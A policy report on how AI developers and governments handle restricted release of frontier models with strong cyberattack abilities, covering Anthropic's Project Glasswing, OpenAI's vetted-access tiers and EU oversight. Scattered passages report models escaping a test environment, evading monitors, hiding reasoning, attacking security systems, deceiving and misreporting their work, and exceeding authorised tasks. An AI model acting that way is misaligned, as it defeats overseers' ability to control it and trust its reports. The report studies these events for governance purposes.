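# Coordination between AI developers and governments over dangerous capabilities, and the role of the EU

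## What restricted release is, and who is involved

Restricted release means that an AI developer offers a model only to chosen users, or to nobody outside the company. Developers have experimented with it since 2019. It became a matter for governments in 2026 because the newest models had become good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and a company that holds such a model back also decides who can use it to defend themselves. American and British testing bodies, the US Department of Commerce and several EU institutions now have some part in these decisions, but how their roles fit together is mostly unsettled.

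The models in question are frontier models, which the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines as the most advanced models available or under development. Because this definition changes with the technology, a frontier model may no longer count as one a year later. A dangerous capability is one that could help cause severe harm, such as the ability to break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Most such capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both protection and attack.

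Suppose a hospital keeps its records in a program whose code is public, and the login page has a flaw that nobody has noticed. An engineer who maintains the program asks an AI model to look for weaknesses. The model returns a description of the flaw and a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. The engineer writes a patch, but a thief who types the same request gets the same answer and can get into the records before anyone installs the patch. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview works in roughly this way, taking a short instruction and access to a program, producing and testing hypotheses about where the program might fail, and returning a report with an exploit. Anthropic did not train the model for this. The skill came with better general reasoning about code, which suggests that a developer cannot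 easily leave out the dangerous part and keep the rest.

### The range of release choices

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of release options, from models no outsider can access to models whose weights, training data and code anyone may download, with many arrangements in between. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The more open the release, the less a developer can control or take back once something has gone wrong.

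A developer that keeps a model for internal use can reverse nearly every decision about it, because its engineers can retrain, limit or delete the model without taking anything away from customers. But an unreleased model can still do harm outside the company, through theft or accident. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, had broken out of a test environment that the company believed to be isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, reject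 the press's talk of models "gone rogue" and blame the people who disabled the safeguards and isolated the environment badly.

The next wider stage of release is to a short list of chosen partners. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can update or shut down every instance with little disruption. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives this as a reason for starting with a small group of users. But the developer cannot take back what partners have already learned, such as a list of flaws they used the model to find. A cautious start also doesn't guarantee that the weights stay private. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them twelve days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI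 Release* (2023).

A developer can also give access to anyone who passes a check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual design, in which approved users reach a version of the model with the sensitive capability through a separate, secured connection, while everyone else gets a version without it. Mosk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both do something similar for security professionals. The developer can remove a user or tighten the criteria at any time. The check is the weak point, because an approved user may have lied to pass it, or may later lend their account or have it stolen.

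In a general release with safeguards, developers do not check who uses the model and rely on other protections instead. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and close accounts. Because the model still runs on their servers, they can fix it for all users at once or withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues report that the safeguards have become more robust but that attackers still get past them at a high rate.

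Developers lose control of a model once they release its weights openly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button". Websites can take down a model, which stops casual users, but anyone who has downloaded a copy can still run it, share it, and train it to stop refusing requests.

Open-weight releases also limit what other developers can achieve by being cautious. In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had scheduled the release of its weights for the same month. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in a simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. On a harder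 test of writing exploits against a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome in 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in an average of twenty. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could obtain from them. For what looks like the same intrusion exercise, Mosk reports averages of 22 steps for Claude Mythos Preview and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. If the settings were comparable, Kimi K3, a model meant for free download, had passed Opus 4.6 but was some way short of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld three months before. Withholding a model therefore delays wide access to such capabilities, though perhaps not for long.

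### From GPT-2 to the safety frameworks

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed fake news, impersonation and automated spam among the likely abuses. OpenAI then released the model in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) records four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August, and finally the full 1.5 billion. During this period, OpenAI also gave four research organisations access to larger versions so that they could study the dangers. They had access under a legal agreement, through a secured interface, or both.

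One of OpenAI's partners, a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University, another partner, asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next size down scored 6.72. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full version. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then, though it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

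The delay in releasing GPT-2 depended heavily on people outside OpenAI. The company had conceded at the start that other researchers could reproduce its results, and they did. A group at Brown University built a similar model and published it, partly to show that it could. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2, announced that he would publish, and changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI could not have stopped either from publishing. By the last stage of the release, Solaiman and colleagues had given up on secrecy because motivated people could copy the work from its description. They left open how a developer should notify the people affected when misuse appears. OpenAI had also asked governments to start measuring the progress of AI capabilities themselves, so that decisions about publication would rest on better evidence.

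OpenAI kept GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on its own servers and let approved users send it requests. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named this practice and set out a theory of it in *Structured Access* (2022). He saw a problem with the older habit of publishing some parts of a dangerous work and withholding others. When know-how has both good and bad uses, partial publication gives users either too little to do anything or enough to do everything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could generate no text at all unless they found substitute code online, which also let them generate the offensive text.

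Shevlane proposed letting people use a model while withholding the information behind it. This takes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those limits by altering or copying the model. Keeping the model on the developer's servers makes both easier to enforce, and lets the developer later revoke a capability that turns out to be harmful. This gives companies a good deal of power, but Shevlane argued that other bodies could make the decisions about access, or governments could regulate those decisions. A year earlier, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had made a more specific proposal for a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets a model early, partly because testers picked by the developer may fear losing their place if they publish unflattering findings.

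The companies wrote rules for themselves instead. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer commits to certain precautions if its models reach certain levels of capability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The early frameworks had little detail on who gets access. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) found that OpenAI mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties in its framework but gave no criteria for trust, and found the same kind of gap across the industry. In April 2025 the Google DeepMind researchers still called the configuration of access controls "relatively nascent".

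By 2026, restricted release had developed faster than the written policies on it. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April, and programmes for vetted users became a normal part of AI developers' business. The purpose had also changed. OpenAI's partners in 2019 studied GPT-2, whereas Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to fix software that they and others depend on, which made access valuable. In July, the European Commission complained that the criteria for access often lacked transparency and that the decisions were often made outside Europe.

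### Which public bodies can ask and which can order

In the United States, the testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Its official name is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its NIST web page. It was renamed under a presidential order of 29 September 2026 that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" in federal usage, as announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

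CAISI can only ask developers to cooperate, but the Commerce Department, which oversees it, can impose legal requirements. In June 2026, Commerce used export controls to require licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also tests frontier models, and it too depends on the developers' cooperation.

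The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The office has more than 125 staff, according to the Commission's *European AI Office*. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the law against companies that make these models. Its powers range from demanding information to imposing fines and, as a last resort, having a model removed from the EU market.

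ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, issues guidance on using AI models securely, and the Commission has asked it to help set up a platform where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out models for defensive work. National authorities, rather than ENISA, enforce the AI Act, but mostly for AI systems, which are the products that companies build on top of models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) makes these authorities responsible for enforcing the bans on harmful practices and the transparency rules for systems outside the AI Office's remit. A national regulator therefore has little direct control over which partners an American developer chooses.

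### Three things to coordinate

Discussions of "coordination" between companies and governments tend not to distinguish information about a capability, the decision to release a model, and the choice of who gets access. OpenAI handled these separately as early as 2019, when it publicly described what GPT-2 could do, released only the smallest version, and let four organisations work with the larger ones.

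The developer usually knows before anyone else what a new model can do. A testing body finds out if the developer gives it access. Rival developers, who may be weeks from the same result, perhaps learn about it from the press. Sharing this information is also risky, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a system can help attackers. So who receives the information and how much detail they get need to be decided, ideally before there is anything urgent to report.

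Once a second company can build the same model, the first company no longer controls whether it is released. Özcan and colleagues observe that one developer can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. A government can bind the companies within its reach, but the leading developers are in the United States and China, rival states that cannot give orders to each other's companies.

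Under restricted release, only named users get access to a model. Mosk notes that Chinese and Russian firms could never get Mythos Preview, and neither could the independent researchers who earn their living by reporting flaws to software companies. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the state where a model is produced can withdraw access within days, even from allies. The AI Office can demand a model for its own tests and force it off the European market, but none of the enforcement powers the Commission lists would let it require a developer to give access to a Dutch hospital or a Polish grid operator.

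## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale. Instead, it gave about fifty organisations access for cybersecurity work only, under an arrangement it named Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It added that other developers would soon have similar models and that some of those developers might be careless. Anthropic wanted to give the people who maintain the most important software a head start.

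### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February. According to the company's *System Card* (2026), which documents the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems. The company had never taken this precaution before.

A small team then spent several weeks using the model to look for vulnerabilities in real software, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The team put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. To stop hundreds of copies from finding the same flaw, they had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain one, then assigned copies to different files, starting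 with the most likely. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

The model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it. This flaw was less dangerous because it would have been hard to exploit.

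Earlier models could also find flaws, but Anthropic was more worried that Mythos Preview could turn them into working attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) gives this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had tried several hundred times to exploit a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser and succeeded twice, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The target was a stripped-down copy of Firefox without the sandbox that normally contains such an attack, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

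In another test, Carlini and colleagues ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

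Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can use such models to fix code before they ship it. They fear the period before that, when attackers would have the models and most old software would still have its flaws.

Anthropic's own rules did not require it to hold the model back. Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated AI research, and judged the catastrophic risks to be low. The system card covers cyberattacks in a separate chapter, and a footnote states that the decision not to release the model did not stem from the policy. So the framework apparently would have let Anthropic sell Mythos Preview to anyone, and the restriction depended on the judgement of the people in charge that spring. Another developer with the same model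 and written rules could have decided differently.

### What the British institute tested

The fullest outside account of the model is the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which used two kinds of exercise. In the simpler kind, the model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest of these tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It had little advantage over other models on easier ones. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, it completed over 85% of the "apprentice"-level tasks, about the same as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's models.

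The gap between Mythos Preview and earlier models appeared in long attacks. The institute's 32-step exercise, "The Last Ones", runs from reconnaissance to control of a simulated corporate network, and the testers estimate that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

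Both networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's would be. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The model also started with access to the network. The institute concluded that, once inside, Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This conclusion is narrower than Anthropic's warning of danger to economies and national security, but many hospitals and town councils run small, weakly defended systems.

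The results were soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic launched the project with eleven partners, all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them in the announcement. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it returned. Anthropic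 also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

Anthropic placed few technical limits on its partners, so the main protection against misuse was the choice of partners. It ran automated monitors to detect signs of misuse, such as someone developing a computer worm, but did not set them to block anything, because honest defenders also need to write exploits and probe for weaknesses.

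Partners searched their own code, and Anthropic scanned more than a thousand open-source projects that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic reported in the 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

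Open-source software took longer, because Anthropic had to persuade other people to fix it. Its staff or one of six outside security firms first reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity and looked for an existing fix. Then they wrote to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic's policy is normally to wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or until about 45 days after a patch appears, if that is sooner. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical.

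Anthropic enlarged the programme on 2 June. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join once they met the company's security requirements. Many worked in sectors that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and health care. Anthropic chose organisations for which an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

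### What Anthropic could not do alone

The 100 million figure is a reasonable way to ration something scarce, but it favours large software vendors and large countries. The grid operator in a country of five million people would rarely reach that figure, however much those people need electricity. Anthropic also made the choice in private. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new participants. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of fourteen countries that the *Financial Times* got from a person familiar with the matter. Seven are EU members, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The EU agency ENISA got access only later.

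The US government was involved in these choices. Anthropic wrote that the June expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. In August, it wrote that it was adding more members together with "partners in the U.S. Government". Anthropic has not published how much the government's views influenced its decisions. In its April announcement, the company had suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might be best suited to host such work in the long term.

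Anthropic also could not make anyone install a patch. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported. Anthropic said the count was low partly because most of the 90-day periods had not run out and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. It also admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly.

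Anthropic's disclosure dashboard counts flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) copied its first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 that maintainers had patched, or 6%. The current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects on 2 November, with 629 patched, or 12%. By then, almost two thirds of the reports had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. The company's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in all, most of which were still waiting for a person to review them. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, but neither they nor Anthropic can easily find out whether a hospital, for example, has installed it.

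Anthropic also struggled to prove its claims. In April, over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes, short codes computed from a document. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text existed in April. The researchers concede that until then, a hash doesn't prove anything about what the document contains.

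Outsiders had only public information to work with. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, searched the public records in April and found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing. About five months into the project, its researcher Patrick Garrity went through Anthropic's list of disclosures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed flaws on the list, while the dashboard above it showed 421. In 18 cases the maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic told them about it. He also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings were real, since it had withdrawn 245. That doubt seems weaker to me than his other points, because 245 is about 9% of the 2,736 entries on the list, close to the 8.6% that Anthropic's figure implies.

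Claude's severity ratings are less reliable. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors hired to check 198 of its reports agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of them. But Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and software maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Headlines about thousands of critical flaws therefore probably overstated the danger, although the number of serious flaws is still large.

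Anthropic also had to guess how close its competitors were, since it cannot see their unreleased models. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. UK AISI, which tests models from several developers, had better information. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI had tested GPT-5.5 by mid-May, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

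### Was the restriction justified?

Some security experts thought Anthropic was advertising. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding the details.

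flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026), a briefing for company boards, cites an experiment with two open-weight models. They produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75, and two of these matched flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. The briefing advises companies not to pay extra for the model until someone independent has verified its abilities.

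This is good evidence that cheap models can spot some of the same flaws. Anthropic had conceded something similar in April, when it told defenders without access to start with the models already on sale. But the experiment tested only discovery, and Anthropic's main worry was that a model could build an attack from a flaw and link it to others. UK AISI tested whether models could carry an attack through many steps, and Mythos Preview did things in those tests that no other model had done. UK AISI had no product to sell, and its results support Anthropic's claim of a real jump in ability. Withholding the model could be prudent and also bring in customers, and the results don't show whether it was the best response.

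Others could object that the programme was too small. Anthropic's own estimate supports this objection: in the June post that expanded membership to about 200 organisations, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. But admitting the independent researchers who were excluded at first would have meant more people finding flaws when maintainers already could not keep up, and more accounts for criminals to steal. The backlog is a reason to admit people who can fix code before those who can only search it for flaws.

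### From Mythos to Fable

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The work may have been nearly complete when Anthropic wrote the June post, but outsiders had no way to tell.

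Claude Fable 5 blocks requests in certain high-risk areas and falls back on an older model, Opus 4.8, to handle them, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model*. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Three days after the launch, a US export order led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

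Anthropic then widened access to the model's results without giving people the model itself. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, describes a scanning product in which Mythos 5 searches a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot ask the model for an exploit. The company also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, paid in credits for its models. The credits can help automate checking and patching, but they do not pay volunteers for their time.

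New versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed on 1 September with the same division between the public and vetted users, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. In October, Anthropic replaced the single list of Glasswing members with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Review |
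|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Handling incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Target of two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | In depth, with the US government; no target |

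An independent researcher can now apply for the lowest level with a passport and a phone camera. Existing Glasswing members moved to the highest.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so Anthropic now restricts the public through safeguards rather than by withholding the model. Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 had also overtaken Mythos 5.1 on a test of cyberattack scenarios, scoring 67.6% with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1.

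The length of the defenders' head start depends on which later model is taken to have ended it. The public got a model of this class after nine weeks, but with limits on the use of its attack skills. Among competitors' models, GPT-5.5 was already close in May, and the open-weight Kimi K3 was some way behind in July. When Garrity checked Anthropic's dashboard near the end of the summer, it showed 421 patched flaws in open-source software, out of more than 26,000 that Anthropic's models had flagged.

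## OpenAI sets different rules for similar models

On 14 April, one week after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that it would let more people use its models for cybersecurity work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it promised to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic had picked its partners, whereas OpenAI wanted people to qualify by proving who they were. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

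About nine days later, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale. The UK AI Security Institute soon tested it and found it close to Mythos Preview. OpenAI had said in April that it expected its current kind of safeguards to be good enough for more powerful models. In June, Anthropic still thought its own safeguards were too weak for a general release. OpenAI may have had better safeguards, or it may have accepted more risk. Either way, anyone with a subscription could use a model much like the one Anthropic was holding back, with only OpenAI's safeguards to stop them from using it for attacks.

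### How OpenAI vets users

OpenAI started the programme on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that safeguards against attackers also hinder engineers checking their own code. OpenAI therefore relaxed the safeguards for people who verified their identity.

GPT-5.4-Cyber, announced in April, was a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer requests. It could also examine compiled software without the source code, which helps analysts study malware. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers who did not want their data retained, or who used the model through another company's platform, because it could not see what they were doing.

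GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asks for a working exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a site runs a vulnerable version. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but declines to run it against a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the attack. OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so users who passed the extra vetting mainly gained permission to use skills that the generally available model already had.

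The programme is now called Daybreak Access. OpenAI sets out its levels on a help page, which described them as follows in late November:

| Level | Who can apply | Typical work | Safeguards on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Reviewing and patching code | Standard |
| Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on a paid plan | Analysing malware, sorting flaws, handling incidents | Standard |
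| Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised attacks to test a system, writing exploits | Reduced |

An individual who applies for Blue must prove their identity and protect their account with a physical security key, which makes the account much harder to steal. OpenAI then reviews the application. In April, the company promised "clear, objective criteria", but it also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is a matter of judgement. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers.

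OpenAI has a separate arrangement for organisations without security staff. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) lists sixteen consultancies and security companies that can use the models on their customers' behalf. A hospital could hire one of them to test its network without needing access to the model itself. Three of the sixteen (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks) were also among Glasswing's first partners, so some large American companies had early access to both developers' tools.

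Anthropic's October rules resemble OpenAI's. Both companies admit individuals at the lowest level and reserve attack work for organisations. The companies differed most in the spring, when the capability was new and a head start for defenders mattered most.

### Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, has two relevant levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The framework requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches Critical, whereas Anthropic's framework played no part in the company's decision on Mythos Preview.

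On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It had already halted some training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that halt lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

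Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In April, Anthropic had been the more cautious company. A government that relied on whichever company seemed more careful would have had to switch from Anthropic to OpenAI within four months.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In a separate exercise led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and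 ran commands on the host computer.

OpenAI still judged the model safe enough to release. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI has further layers of protection, so these figures do not measure the share of attacks that would succeed, but they suggest that its earlier models relied heavily on the other layers. OpenAI also set traps to test whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems when given a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

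OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited group of Daybreak organisations and then to paying customers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at keeping incriminating details out of its written reasoning, which OpenAI partly relies on to monitor its models. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

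On 28 September, OpenAI did hold a model back, announcing that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

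This was a sacrifice for a company about to hold its annual developer conference. But OpenAI had set the standard, run the tests and made the decision itself, and a rival with a similar model had no duty to do the same. By late November, OpenAI was offering a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous model is more likely to come out when several developers can each release it, even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but the most optimistic member disagrees and makes it public by mentioning it at a conference, which decides the matter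 for the whole group.

Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to build it has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. If five developers judge independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%. In general, if *n* developers each make the mistake independently with probability *p*, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance grows with *n* even if each developer is just as careful, because there are more developers who could make the mistake.

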